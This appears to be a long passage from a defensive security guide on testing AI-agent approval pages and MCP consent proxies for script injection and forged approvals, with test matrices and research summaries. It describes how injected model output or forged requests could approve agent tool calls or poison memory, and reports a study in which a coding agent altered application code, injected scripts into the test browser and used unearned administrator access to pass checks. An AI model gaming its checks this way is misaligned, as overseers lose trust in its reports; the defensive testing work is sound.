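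Starting a cookie's name with __Host- prevents a neighbouring subdomain from setting it for the consent page's host. Browsers accept such a cookie only if it comes over a secure connection, has the Secure attribute, applies to every path on the host and doesn't name a wider domain. Obsidian describes the prefix as binding the cookie to an exact origin, but the protection is slightly weaker, because a service on another port of the same host could still set one.

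Obsidian's example is the website builder Wix. The cookie on Wix's MCP consent page had the Secure, HttpOnly and SameSite=Lax attributes but no __Host- prefix, so a subdomain could set another cookie with the same name. The researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over a Wix subdomain and simulated this by changing the address settings on their own computer. The test shows that Wix's cookie check would have failed in that situation, but it doesn't show that any Wix subdomain was open to takeover.

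### Client identities and what Obsidian's counts measure

A consent page that requires separate approval for each client can still mislead the approver, because dynamic registration lets an attacker's program register under the name of a well-known application. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) classifies flaws into nine types, including weak registration checks and consent page bypass.

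Client ID metadata documents let the consent page show a domain that the authorization server has verified. The client's ID is an https address, and the server fetches a document from that address containing the client's name and redirect addresses. The Model Context Protocol (2025) requires the server to check that the ID in the document matches the address exactly, and that the document lists the redirect address in the request. An attacker can still choose a familiar name but can't easily publish the document on the real company's domain.

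This doesn't verify which program receives the code on a loopback address. A malicious program on the developer's laptop could present a well-known application's ID and wait for the code at a local port. The protocol therefore recommends an extra warning when a client has only loopback redirect addresses. Fetching a document from an address that a stranger supplied also creates a risk, since the address could point to a private service on the server's network. The server should block such addresses.

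The Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July that it had deprecated dynamic registration in favor of metadata documents. Dynamic registration still works and can be removed no earlier than the first protocol revision released on or after July 28, 2027. Obsidian hopes the change will let more providers connect directly to AI applications, which would remove the proxy and its shared ID. A proxy that adopts metadata documents still needs a consent page, because an attacker can publish a metadata document too.

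Obsidian found that 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers (3.8%) supported metadata documents. Like the earlier 27 of 660 (4.1%), this figure measures support for a feature, not the share of servers that are vulnerable. An authorization endpoint without dynamic registration may have no MCP proxy in front of it, and a proxy that uses the older method can be safe if it handles consent correctly. The two samples contain different kinds of server, so the percentages don't show which method was more common among MCP servers. Obsidian doesn't say how many servers it checked for the consent flaws, so its study can't provide a failure rate.

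### The official requirements

The Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional, but its guidance sets firm requirements for proxies that use one fixed ID. Most of these requirements correspond to a failure that Obsidian described.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Show the client's name | The approver can notice a client she didn't start |
| Show the scopes requested from the provider | The provider may skip the page that would have listed them |
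| Show the registered redirect address | It reveals where access will go, even if the client's name is false |
| Protect the form against CSRF and forbid framing | Another site can't submit the form or disguise the button |
| Record approved client IDs for each user, and check them before contacting the provider | Approval of one client doesn't cover another |
| Require an exact match for the redirect address | A loose pattern could admit an attacker's address |
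| Create a random state value, store it only after approval and accept it once | An approval can't be finished in another browser or used again |
| Give consent cookies the __Host- prefix and tie them to one client ID | A subdomain can't plant one, and one client's approval can't serve for another |

The guidance suggests that state values expire after about ten minutes. It also specifies SameSite=Lax for consent cookies, because the browser would not send a Strict cookie when the approver returns from the provider through a cross-site redirect.

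Developers can choose whether to follow these rules. Even a server that displays every required item can skip the check when the browser is redirected back, so an operator can't confirm that a proxy is safe by looking at its consent page.

### Cloudflare's single-use handle and stored request

In the October 2026 version of its guide, Cloudflare moves most of these checks into a library and leaves the developer to write the page. When the approver opens the consent page, the library stores the client's request on the server and returns a single-use handle. The page's form contains this handle instead of the client's ID and redirect address. The library also sets a __Host- cookie and adds headers that prevent clickjacking by forbidding framing.

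When she clicks Allow, the library checks the handle against the cookie in her browser. The handle therefore serves as a session-bound anti-forgery token, and a handle that an attacker obtained would not match her cookie. Each handle works only once, so a repeated or copied form submission can't create a second approval.

The server then completes the request from its own storage. If the form contained the client ID and redirect address instead, someone who could alter the form could get approval for a different client from the one on the screen. Likewise, on the developer's approval page for shell commands, the browser should send back a reference and a decision, never the command. Payment systems can go further and have the approver sign the exact action.

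The scopes are an exception in Cloudflare's example because the approver can untick some of them, and the form has to send back her choices. A developer who builds a similar page without the library should compare the returned scopes with the stored request, so that an altered form can only reduce the permission.

If the proxy relies on GitHub or another provider for sign-in, the library starts a second check after she approves. It stores the request again, creates a state value and ties it to her browser with another __Host- cookie. When a browser returns from GitHub, the library compares the state value with the cookie and rejects a code that arrives in a different browser. Square's server lacked this check. The first cookie, which exists before she approves, only links the form to her browser.

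The library doesn't encode the client's name or other text for display. Any of that text can come from an attacker's client, and a script in an unencoded name could approve that client's request, as a script in PraisonAI's tool arguments could. Cloudflare's examples prevent this with a template system that encodes every value automatically.

Cloudflare's examples also leave some display choices to the developer. The library returns the verified domain of a client that uses a metadata document, but neither sample page shows it. The sample for GitHub sign-in omits the scopes as well, although the same guide and the official requirements call for them. The other sample lists the scopes with every box already ticked, so an approver who clicks Allow without changing anything grants all the access the client requested. A cautious developer could leave write permissions unticked by default.

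## Testing rendered model output for script injection

A page that fails to encode a command or a client's name usually looks normal, because most commands and names contain no markup. A rendered-output test exposes the fault by loading text that contains markup into the real page and checking how the browser interpreted it. Developers can run the test without a language model or a working attack.

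### One test, step by step

The test text is a marker, a harmless element with an attribute that appears nowhere else on the page. The bold "hotfix" note from the earlier example becomes one with an added attribute:

`<b data-probe="q7x2">hotfix</b>`

If the approval page doesn't encode the marker, a program can find the resulting element by its attribute. To test the command field of her approval page, the developer could write a program that does the following:

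1. Start a fresh copy of the approval server, with a stand-in for the shell tool that runs nothing.
2. Create a pending request with the marker in its command, through the same function that the agent program uses to store a tool call.
3. Open the approval page as the approver in an automated browser, which is a real browser under the test program's control.
4. Wait for the whole marker to appear as visible text.
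5. Search for elements with the marker's attribute, and fail the test if there are any.
6. Check for scripts, network requests and CSP violations that the page shouldn't produce.
7. Wait a few seconds, then ask the server whether the request is still undecided.

Writing straight to the database in step 2 would be easier, but it could produce a request that no agent could create. For example, if the agent program rejects angle brackets in tool names, a test that bypasses that check reports a flaw that nobody can exploit.

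Step 4 has to come before step 5 because a blank page contains no marker elements and would pass step 5. Many dashboards load their requests by script after the page opens, so a test that searches too early always passes. Step 4 can also catch shortened commands if the developer puts the marker at the end of a long one. She should check the text as the browser displays it, because the page's underlying text includes text hidden by style rules. Even the displayed text can include words that run past the edge of a box, so she should also take a screenshot of a long command.

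An ordinary search in step 5 doesn't look inside frames or shadow trees, which are self-contained parts of a page that some interface components create. The test has to search those separately.

### Scripts, requests and decisions

The marker can't show whether injected code would run, so step 6 needs a second marker, a script element that only sets a variable. The test fails if the variable changes.

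Browsers don't run script elements that a page inserts through innerHTML, although they do run some other kinds of injected code. The variable can therefore stay unchanged even when the page has an XSS flaw. The search for marker elements covers this case because the script element still appears in the parsed page.

The test should also record every address the page tries to contact and fail if any is not on a short list of expected addresses. This catches remote images in a model's explanation. The test machine should block outside traffic so that a failed test doesn't contact a stranger's server.

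When CSP blocks something, the browser sends the page an event that describes the violation. The test program can listen for these events if it adds its listener before the page loads. A violation caused by a marker should fail the test even though the policy worked, because the encoding failed and only CSP prevented harm. Before running the test, the developer has to remove any violations that the page produces with ordinary text.

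Step 7 reads the decision from the server because injected code could change what the page displays. The harmless markers don't approve anything, so this step mainly catches a page that automatically approves a request when it opens. It takes almost no extra work to add a second pending request and a copy of the approval settings, and to check that neither has changed.

### What each kind of check misses

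A test can examine the HTML that the server returns, the page after the browser has parsed it, or the browser's behaviour.

| What the test examines | Faults it finds | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Returned HTML | Text that the server inserts without encoding | Markdown that the browser converts; live updates; text that a script reads and inserts again |
| Parsed page | Unwanted elements and attributes, whether the server or a script created them | Views that the test doesn't open; elements that appear only after a click; effects that leave no element behind |
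| Browser behaviour | Scripts that run; remote images; decisions that nobody made | Injected markup that does nothing until someone clicks it; code that needs a different browser |

Checking the returned HTML is fast and needs no browser. GitLab's *HTML injection*, which documents a check in its security scanner, describes such a test, which looks for the injected value in the server's responses. If a dashboard receives pending requests as JSON, the returned HTML contains no model text, so the test can pass even if the page's script later inserts that text unsafely.

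The test can also raise false alarms. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent search web applications for XSS flaws. The agent often reported success after finding its test code in the returned HTML, but many of the reported attacks failed when the researchers replayed them in a real browser.

Checking the parsed page is an established method. The survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes KameleonFuzz, which loads test inputs in a real browser and compares the resulting tree of elements with patterns that indicate an attack. A marker with a unique attribute makes the comparison much simpler because the test only has to check for that marker.

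Some scanners combine the methods. Escape, a security-testing company, documents a scanner that first submits a random value and checks whether it appears in the page. If it does, the scanner submits code and checks for signs that it ran, such as a dialog box. Braun, in *Security Review*, manually tested the HTML sanitizer in the mail program Thunderbird in a similar way. He read the sanitized output, then opened all of it in a browser and confirmed that no scripts ran and no outside resources loaded.

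Tests of an approval page should mainly check the parsed page, with its behaviour as a secondary check. Checking the returned HTML is still useful as a quick test on every code change.

### Five fields, four views and six markers

The same command may appear on several pages, each with its own display code. Suppose the developer's program shows five fields that outsiders can influence: the tool name, argument names, argument values, the agent name and the explanation. They appear in four views:

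- the approval page for one request
- the list of pending requests when it first loads
- the same list when a new request arrives by live update
- the history page

She uses six forms of marker, each aimed at a different mistake.

| Marker | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|
| An ordinary element with the unique attribute | The page doesn't encode text between tags |
| A script element that sets a variable | Injected scripts can run, or only CSP stops them |
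| Quotation marks of both kinds, followed by the unique attribute | The text can end an attribute's value and add a new attribute |
| The closing tag of a script or text box, followed by the ordinary marker | The text can escape from an element that should contain only text |
| A Markdown image at a test address | The page loads remote images |
| The ordinary marker with its angle brackets already written as HTML codes | A later script decodes the text and inserts it as HTML |

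Together these give 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 cases. At two seconds each, they take four minutes. The developer can cut this to 24 page loads by putting the same form of marker in all five fields of one request, with a different attribute value in each to show which field failed. One broken field can hide another, so after a failure she should test the fields separately.

The expected result depends on the field. In a command, the page should show the marker exactly as written. In a Markdown explanation, a sanitizer may remove the marker or keep the bold text, and either can be safe. DOMPurify keeps attributes that start with "data-" by default, so the unique attribute may survive even if there is no security flaw. For explanations, the test should check every element and attribute against the page's list of permitted ones.

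To test the history page, the program first has to deny the request, which moves the request there. It then checks that the stored decision is still a denial. If a view doesn't display one of the fields, the developer should keep the test case and record that she expects no text, since a colleague may add the field later.

### Generated inputs

Six markers cover the mistakes the developer thought of. A generator can test for others by randomly combining tags, quotation marks, comments and Markdown around a marker. Nobody has to predict the right output for each input, because the same conditions apply to all of them: no marker element, no change to the watched variable and nothing outside the permitted list. The program should save every input that fails so that the developer can repeat the test.

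Generated inputs are especially useful for testing sanitizers, which have to parse HTML exactly as the browser does. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) tested 11 server-side sanitizers in five programming languages with a generator of hard-to-parse HTML, and automatically bypassed all but two. In the slides *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, Klein counts 16 new bypasses and says the sanitizers' parsing was on average less than 60% similar to the browsers'.

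Every sanitizer in the study also removed some harmless input. On an approval page, this could delete part of an explanation the approver needs, which is another reason not to pass commands through sanitizers.

The consequences of a sanitizer bypass depend on what the surrounding program can do. The security company Sonar found bypasses in the note-taking application Joplin that let attackers run arbitrary commands on the user's computer. A script injected into an agent's approval page could similarly trigger commands by clicking the Approve button.

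More inputs don't guarantee better coverage. *Structural Learning of Attack Vectors for Generating Mutated XSS Attacks* (2010) describes a generator that could produce more than 1.5 million inputs, but the researchers used 928 on one application and 300 on another. They found 27 flaws and missed 4, a detection rate of 87%. Both applications are now very old, so this rate is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a modern approval page. The 2024 study gives no detection rate because the number of bypasses its generator missed is unknown.

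The developer could run the 120 fixed cases on every code change and the generator overnight.

### Turning a reported flaw into a regression test

A regression test repeats the conditions of an old fault to check that it hasn't returned. For the PraisonAI flaw, OSV recommends putting markup with a script element in a tool argument, then checking that the page contains escaped text and no script element. PraisonAI's approval page had its own script, so the test must look specifically for the injected one. The harmless script marker makes the injected script easy to identify and keeps a working attack out of the project's test files.

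The maintainers should first run the test on version 4.6.58, the last affected release in OSV's list, where it should fail. If it passes there, it does not detect the flaw. The test should then pass on 4.6.59.

PraisonAI's server built the whole page, so checking the returned HTML would have found this flaw. If the maintainers later moved the display code into a browser script, that check could still pass even if the new script had the same flaw. A test in a real browser would work before and after the change.

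The recommended test covers only tool arguments. Each of the other fields that the advisory says to encode needs its own test case, and so does every other view. Snyk's *Cross-site Scripting (XSS) Affecting praisonai package* (2026) dates an earlier XSS flaw in PraisonAI to April and lists versions before 4.5.126 as affected. This is probably the flaw in agent output that the maintainers fixed before anyone reported the one in the approval page. If they had tested every display of agent text with a marker in April, they would probably have found the approval page flaw two months sooner.

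DOMPurify's history also shows the value of testing related cases. One of its checks is supposed to stop text in an attribute from closing an element that contains only text. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-15599* reports that the check omitted the textarea element until version 3.2.7. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-0540* (2026), it omitted five other elements until version 3.3.2. A regression test for textarea alone would have passed on version 3.3.1 despite those five gaps.

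A test that calls the sanitizer directly can also miss faults in how the page uses it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-41239* (2026) describes a DOMPurify option that removes template expressions, which some web frameworks evaluate as code. Before version 3.4.0, the option worked when DOMPurify returned a string but not when it returned a tree of elements. A test of the string output would have missed the fault on a page that used the tree.

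Klein, Barber and colleagues (2022) found in *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* that most of the sanitizers website developers had written themselves would fail to prevent XSS in a slightly different context. A test result from the approval page therefore doesn't carry over to the history page, even if both pages call the same function.

### Why prompting a model is a weaker test

Another approach is to ask the agent's model to write a script and check whether it does. The language model scanner garak includes prompts that request scripts and Markdown links or images, and its detectors search the model's responses for known strings and patterns. Another scanner, Augustus, includes tests for Markdown injection and XSS, according to its page on pkg.go.dev, a directory of Go software.

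garak's detectors never open a page. If the model refuses, the test passes, even if the approval page would run any script it received. If the model complies, the test fails, even if the page encodes everything correctly. Neither result can show whether the page is safe.

A model's refusal to write a script when asked directly isn't reliable evidence of how it will handle later requests. It may still copy a script from a bug report or propose an ordinary edit to a web page that contains one.

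Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, also attribute XSS in language model applications to unsafe display of the output, and they describe the model as a new route for the attacker's text. In one of their examples, DeepSeek's chat page ran code that the model had decoded from a disguised string. A filter that searched only the user's input for script elements would have missed it.

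They also tested seven models, though on a different attack, in which an outsider makes the application's server send requests. The models differed substantially in how often the attack worked. If the same is true of XSS, switching models could change a scanner's result without any change to the page.

Prompt tests still help estimate how easily an outsider can get markup into a pending request. For example, garak's Markdown image tests can show whether a model will put private text into an image URL. The rendered-output test then shows whether the approver's browser would request that image.

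### What general scanners find

A conventional web scanner crawls an application from outside, submits test strings through forms and URLs, and looks for signs that they ran as script. On an approval page, the dangerous text comes from the agent, and the approver may have nothing to fill in. A scanner that can't make the agent propose an action may therefore find only an empty approval list.

The flaw also resembles stored XSS, in which an application saves the text and displays it later, perhaps on another page. According to *Dancer in the Dark* (2025), few researchers have tried to detect stored XSS without access to the server's code, and scanners did poorly at it in an early evaluation.

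Scanners do much better on simple examples. In *A Targeted Assessment of Cross-Site Scripting Detection Tools*, Pala, Pisu and colleagues (2023) tested five open-source scanners on a deliberately flawed practice application. All five found the flaws in text that the server returned immediately at the low and medium difficulty levels, and most also found the stored ones. Flaws in the page's own scripts were harder to find. The researchers then built a page that placed input in a single-quoted attribute and encoded angle brackets but not single quotation marks. Only one scanner produced code that worked against it. The developer's third marker checks for this mistake.

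Newer scanners explore more of an application. In *SpiderSapien*, Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) compared their scanner with six others on nine web applications. Their scanner found 32 XSS flaws across seven of the applications. The other six together found 29, all in three applications, and none of the six found flaws in more than two applications. The total number of flaws is unknown, so detection rates can't be calculated from these counts.

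Olsson and colleagues explain that scanners often miss controls that look like buttons but use other HTML elements. Scanners may also click outside a pop-up form and close it before filling it in. They could have the same problems with an approval page that shows a command's details only after a click. The developer's own test avoids these problems because she knows which control to click.

A coding agent with access to the source code can search places that an outside scanner can't reach. Lyu and colleagues gave such an agent a budget of $20 per application. In 45 applications with a known XSS flaw, it found that flaw in 36% and only a different one in another 13%. It also reported 30 flaws in 50 applications where the researchers knew of none. Of these, 24 were new, and maintainers have acknowledged 12.

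Those results depended on a strict check of each finding. With a simpler check, which tested only whether code ran in the browser, the agent reported 111 flaws, of which only 10 were real. In a preliminary study, the researchers had seen the agent change the application's code, insert scripts directly into the test browser or use administrator privileges that a real attacker wouldn't have. The stricter check repeats each attack on a fresh copy of the application, with only the access an attacker would have. It accepted no false findings in the evaluation.

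An agent that can edit the tests for its own approval page could likewise make a faulty page pass. A person should review changes to those tests, and the final run should use a copy of the page and tests that the agent can't alter. Even without tampering, a clean result from such a search is limited evidence, since the agent missed the known flaw in almost two thirds of the applications.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find places where untrusted text enters a page. Lyu and colleagues say it also produces many false alarms, but they give no rate. In *Using Unit Testing to Detect Sanitization Flaws*, Mohammadi, Chu and Lipford (2018) point out that these tools can check whether a program uses a sanitizing function but not whether the function is right for the place where it is used. Their method extracts the sanitizing steps from the code and tests them with generated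 attacks. In a medical records application, it found a previously unknown flaw where the developers had used HTML encoding inside an event handler.

They add that some faults appear only in a real browser, or only after someone moves the mouse over an element. The developer's test should therefore open menus, expand long arguments and hover over elements with tooltips before its final checks. It must not click the real Approve button, because that would invalidate step 7.

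No published study measures how often any of these methods finds XSS flaws in approval pages for agents. The available figures come from other kinds of applications. An approval page with few views and a known list of fields should be much easier to test completely.

### When to repeat the tests

A passing result applies only to the versions of the page and browser that were tested. Browsers sometimes change how they parse unusual HTML, which can fix old faults or create new ones. *String Solving with Word Equations and Transducers* (2015) adapts a published attack example because the original no longer worked in modern browsers. The developer should run her tests in each browser that approvers use, and repeat them when those browsers change. Testing in two browsers doubles the 120 cases to 240.

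Upgrading the sanitizer or Markdown converter also requires a full test run, because a new version can change default settings as well as fix flaws. Delaying upgrades is no safer, because flaws in older versions may go unfixed. Exploit Intel reports that DOMPurify's developers never fixed the textarea flaw in the 2.x series.

Views that nobody listed are harder to cover. The 120 cases leave out emails, exported reports, error pages and debugging tools, all of which may display a command. The developer can have her test program read the server's list of routes and fail if any route lacks a marker case. This check misses displays outside the server, such as a chat notification or a company log viewer, which she has to find by tracing where the text goes.

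The test server may also differ from the one that approvers use. A proxy can remove the CSP header, for example, or a company can add its own script to every page. A short test on the production server, with harmless markers and a tool that does nothing, can catch such differences.

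## Testing whether an approval can be forged

The forgery tests check that only an authenticated request from the approval page itself can change a decision or an approval setting. Like the marker tests, they need no language model or working attack. The developer sends her own server many requests that it should refuse and a few that it should accept, then checks what changed.

### The 48 cases

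Suppose the developer's program has four endpoints that matter: one each to approve a pending request, deny it, change the approval settings, and add a tool to the allowlist of tools that run without review. An HTTP request to an endpoint can come from the approval page, a page on another port of the same computer, or another site, or it can arrive without an Origin header. It can carry no credentials, a valid session cookie, or both a valid session cookie and a valid anti-forgery token. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 cases, and each cell below covers four of them, one for each endpoint.

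| Source of the request | No credentials | Session only | Session and token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval page, port 4100 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Page on port 5173 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Another site | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| No Origin header | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The 4 acceptances matter as much as the 44 refusals, because a test program with a misspelled field name would also get those 44 refusals. The developer should start each case from a request that works and change only its source or credentials.

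In 16 of the 44 refusals, only one thing is wrong. Four of these have the right origin and session but no token, so they test the token check alone. The other 12 have a valid session and token but a wrong or missing origin, so they test the origin check alone. If the server accepts any of these 12, its origin check is missing or broken, though the flaw may not be exploitable because an outside attacker would rarely have the token. In the remaining 28 cases, one working check can hide the failure of another.

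A server that relies on origin checks and has no tokens needs only 32 test cases, and the 4 with the right origin and a session should succeed. If the server uses Go's CrossOriginProtection, the 4 cases with a session and no Origin header will also succeed, because Go allows requests that lack both the Origin and Sec-Fetch-Site headers. To block them, the developer would have to add a stricter rule for the approval endpoints.

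Other programs may need more rows. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe forged requests that write false information into an assistant's long-term memory, where the model may later use it. An endpoint that edits the agent's memory would add 12 cases.

The developer should run the matrix on a default installation as well as on her own configuration. Network-AI's original approval inbox had no sign-in, so it would presumably have accepted all 24 approve and deny cases.

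### Judging by what the server stored

For each case, the test program does the following:

1. Reset the server's data and create a pending request for a stand-in tool that only counts how often it runs.
2. Copy the stored decision, the approval settings and the allowlist.
3. Send the request.
4. Wait a moment, then read the same data straight from the server's storage and compare.
5. Check the stand-in tool's count.

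The reset is necessary because request 42 can be decided only once, so a second attempt to approve it would fail even on a server with no protection.

The stored data is better evidence of whether a forged approval succeeded than the response to the forged request. A browser can block a page on another origin from reading the response after the server has acted, so the test page shows an error even though the approval went through. A server can also reject the change and still return a page with a success code.

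In *Mitch*, Calzavara, Conti and colleagues tested a CSRF detector on 20 websites. The detector, which compares responses, missed at least 7 flaws, 4 of which involved requests that got an empty response whether or not the action worked. It also raised 12 false alarms, 4 of which came from preference pages that looked the same after a failed change as after a successful one.

### Direct requests and real browsers

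A test program can send all 48 requests directly, with any cookie and headers. This is fast and tests the server's own checks. It is also the only practical way to test the 12 cases without an Origin header, because browsers add that header to every POST.

The blog post *csrf and beyond* (2011) predicted that once servers checked the Origin header, a tester might only have to send a foreign value and see whether the server rejected it. Today the direct requests should also carry the Sec-Fetch-Site value a browser would send, which is "same-site" for the other port and "cross-site" for the other site. The developer can then repeat them without that header to test the server's fallback to Origin.

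Direct requests can't show what a browser would send, so the 24 cases from another port and another site also need an automated browser and a test page. The developer can serve that page on port 5173 and open it at 127.0.0.1 to test another port, then at localhost to test another site. She doesn't need a public domain because localhost counts as a different site from 127.0.0.1. Chrome's local network prompt doesn't apply to pages on the same computer, so it can't hide a fault in the server.

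The test page should submit an ordinary web form. A script that sends JSON triggers a preflight, which might be the only reason the test passes. If the endpoint expects JSON, the developer should add a case that sends JSON labelled as plain text.

The two methods can give different results. If the session cookie is SameSite=Lax, the browser leaves it out of a POST from the localhost page, so the "session and token" case reaches the server without a session, and the server refuses it even if its origin check is broken. The direct version includes both the cookie and the token, so only the origin check can block it, and the test exposes the fault. It makes sense to record the results separately and to repeat the browser cases in each browser that approvers use.

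For the 4 cases that should succeed, the test program can click the real buttons. It should do this at both localhost:4100 and 127.0.0.1:4100, because the browser sends a different Origin header for each. If the server accepts only one of these origins, it should redirect people from the other address, or the Approve button will fail for them.

### Adding a command-line client

Some developers prefer to approve requests from a terminal. A command-line client normally sends no Origin header, so it changes the expected results.

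If the client signs in and fetches a token just as the page does, the 4 cases with a session, a token and no Origin header should now succeed, bringing the total to 8 of 48. However, the server can then no longer distinguish the client from a browser whose headers a proxy has removed.

A separate secret for the client avoids this. It adds a fourth credential state and 16 more cases. The secret should work only in requests without an Origin header, since the client has no reason to send one. If the client may approve and deny but not change the settings or the allowlist, 6 of the 64 cases should succeed.

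The agent may be able to run the same client, so the developer should also try to read the secret from inside the agent's environment.

### Wrong, borrowed and expired tokens

A page can send an anti-forgery token that the server never checks. Calzavara and colleagues found this on the job site Indeed, where every vulnerable form had its own token. They found the same mistake on the casting site Starnow and in the shop software Oxid. In *xsrfprobe v3.0 a ground up rewrite*, 0xinfection, who wrote a CSRF testing tool, lists two further faults: a token that isn't tied to the session, and a token tied to a cookie that an attacker can write.

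These cases all use the right origin and a valid session, so that only the token can cause a refusal.

| Token in the request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Empty, or with one character changed | Refuse |
| From another person's session | Refuse |
| From a second session of the same person | Refuse |
| From before the person signed out, or past its expiry time | Refuse |
| A cookie and matching token that the page on port 5173 set | Refuse |
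| From pending request 41, sent with a decision on 42 | Refuse if each request has its own token; accept if one token covers the session |
| The same token again, after a decision on 42 | No change to 42, and the tool doesn't run again |

The test with two sessions of the same person also comes from *csrf and beyond*, which suggests swapping forms between the sessions. The post warns that this test can miss a flaw if another field in the form is out of date, because the server refuses the request over that field and the tester wrongly concludes that the token caused the refusal. An approval form might contain such a field, for example a version number or a timestamp, so the test program should copy only the token.

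The test for planted cookies matters most where several servers share a host name, as on a developer's laptop. *Cookie Crumbles* (Squarcina, Adão and colleagues, 2023) describes a long history of attacks on cookie integrity.

A token that covers a whole session is supposed to work more than once, so the developer can't simply expect the second use to fail. She should instead test that reusing the token has no further effect on a request that already has a decision. She should deny request 42, send an approval for it with the same token, and check that the stored decision is still a denial. She should also send two approvals for the same request at almost the same moment and confirm that the tool ran only once.

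The program can test expiry by moving the server's clock forward. An approver who leaves the page open overnight will run into expiry, and the page should tell her that her decision did not go through.

### GET requests, frames, host names and WebSockets

The decision endpoint may accept a GET even if the page always sends a POST. The developer should repeat each of the 4 successful requests as a GET, with the same values in the URL, once with the token and once without it. None of these 8 requests should change the stored data.

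In *When POST Becomes GET*, Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026) measured how often servers treat POST and GET requests alike. They visited 10,000 popular websites without signing in, recorded the POST requests that the pages sent, and repeated them as GETs. They also sent a GET with no values, to rule out addresses that give the same response whatever values they receive. At least one request passed both tests on 407 sites, which is 4.1% of all the sites and 14.9% of the 2,734 where they had a POST they could repeat.

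Most of these sites probably have no CSRF flaw. The crawler avoided actions that looked destructive, search and filtering were the most common functions among the matches, and a matching response doesn't prove that anything changed on the server. A smaller test, closer to the danger on an approval page, covered 115 requests that contained anti-forgery tokens. With a wrong token, 7 of these requests, on 2 sites, failed as a POST but worked as a GET.

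According to Golinelli and colleagues, the mistake is easier to make in plain PHP and some configurations of Spring MVC and ASP.NET Core, because they accept several HTTP methods and combine values from the URL and the request body. In Flask or Rails, a developer has to allow the second method explicitly.

The framing test needs a real browser. A test page loads the approval page in a frame, and the test program clicks where the Approve button would be, then reads the stored decision. The test page should be served from 127.0.0.1 on port 5173. If it were on another site, the browser could withhold a SameSite cookie and show only a sign-in form in the frame, which would hide the missing frame-ancestors rule.

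To test host names, the program sends an otherwise valid request directly, with the same unknown name in the Host and Origin headers, as happens in DNS rebinding. The server should refuse such requests to the four endpoints, and also to the approval page and the list of pending requests, since a rebinding attack begins by reading that page and list.

If the approval page uses a WebSocket, the test page should try to open one from each foreign origin. Some servers accept the connection and then wait for a secret, so an open connection isn't a failure by itself. The program should listen for a few seconds and fail the test if any information about a pending request arrives. If the approver's decisions also travel over the WebSocket, the program should repeat the approve and deny cases there, which adds 24 cases.

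### Listing every route and refusing by default

The matrix covers only the endpoints that the developer remembered to include. In MLflow, nobody had added the new assistant's path prefix to the origin check. According to Crosley, the repair added that prefix. Another new prefix would also be unprotected until somebody added it.

Refusing requests by default is safer than listing the addresses to protect. The server checks the origin and credentials of every request before it looks up the route, with a short list of exceptions such as the sign-in page. If a developer forgets to list an exception, something stops working and a user complains, but a missing entry in a list of protected addresses has no visible effect.

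A test can then compare the whole server with that design:

1. Read the list of registered routes from the web framework, with the methods that each one accepts.
2. Compare it with a written list that marks each route as public, private to read, or able to change something. Fail if a route is missing from the written list.
3. Send each route that changes something a request with a valid session and token but a foreign Origin, and check the stored data.
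4. Send each private route a request with no credentials, and fail if it returns any data.

Step 4 would have caught Network-AI's incomplete fix, which protected decisions but not the list of pending requests. If a route contains an id, the program must supply a real one. Otherwise the server may answer "not found", which would hide the missing check.

Crosley estimates that a route test for MLflow would take about 20 lines of code. His version calls MLflow's own function to check whether it counts each route as protected. Sending a request is stronger evidence, because the function can return the right answer even if the server never calls it.

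A framework's route list may omit some routes, including those of a second application mounted inside the first. Plug-ins can also add routes, so the test should run with every plug-in switched on.

Applications built on a framework with CSRF protection on by default still need these tests, because developers switch the protection off. *Coding Practices and Recommendations of Spring Security for Enterprise Applications* (2020) examined 28 applications and found 17 instances of disabled CSRF tokens. Static analysis can find some of these cases without running the server. SonarSource documents a rule that flags Django applications without the CSRF component and individual views that developers have exempted. The default protection can also be faulty. *Where We Stand (or Fall)*, an evaluation of CSRF defences in popular frameworks, points out that one vulnerable framework weakens many applications.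 A framework upgrade is therefore a good time to repeat the tests.

### Research on automated detection

Researchers have tried to find CSRF flaws without the inside knowledge of an application that its developer has. The main difficulty is deciding which requests need protection, because a password change can look like a harmless search from outside.

Pellegrino, Johns and colleagues (2017) presented *Deemon*, which they believed was the first automated tool for the task. A tester records ordinary actions in a browser. Deemon replays them on a copy of the application and records the database queries that each request causes. It treats a query that occurs only once as a sign of an important change, since queries for logging and session upkeep repeat constantly. It then sends each important request again, without any value that looks like an anti-forgery token, and checks whether the same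 query runs. It can restore a saved copy of the whole machine between tests.

The researchers applied Deemon to ten open-source PHP applications. Of 1,380 recorded requests, 1,186 changed the database, but Deemon classed only 164 as important. The change happened again in 29 tests, and 17 of those were exploitable, across four applications. Eleven of the other 12 came from one forum program, where Deemon had wrongly treated the administrator's secret key as a fixed value and left it in the requests.

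Several of the applications protected some operations but not others. OpenCart and AbanteCart required tokens from administrators but not from customers, even for changes to customers' account details. Mautic, a marketing program, protected creating and editing records but not deleting them. A developer who tests only the approve endpoint could miss a similar gap in the deny or settings endpoints.

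Deemon also missed flaws. Many of its tests failed because the request depended on an earlier step that the test left out, so a failed test didn't show that the application was safe. Calzavara and colleagues later ran Mitch on three applications that Deemon had tested, in the same versions, and found three flaws in Oxid, where Deemon had reported none. Deemon tries only actions that a tester has recorded, which may explain the difference.

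Mitch works without access to the server. It uses a classifier, trained on 5,828 requests from 60 websites, to recognize requests that need protection. A tester uses a site from one account, and Mitch repeats those requests from a page on another site in the session of a second account. In a test on 20 websites, it found 191 requests that needed protection and reported 47 flaws, of which the researchers could exploit 35, a precision of 74%. The 7 known misses give a detection rate of 83%, but this is probably too high, because the researchers looked for misses only among requests that the classifier had already marked as needing protection. Mitch also can't detect a change that has no visible effect in the browser, such as the addition of a tool to PraisonAI's allowlist, which produced no sign until the agent next used the tool.

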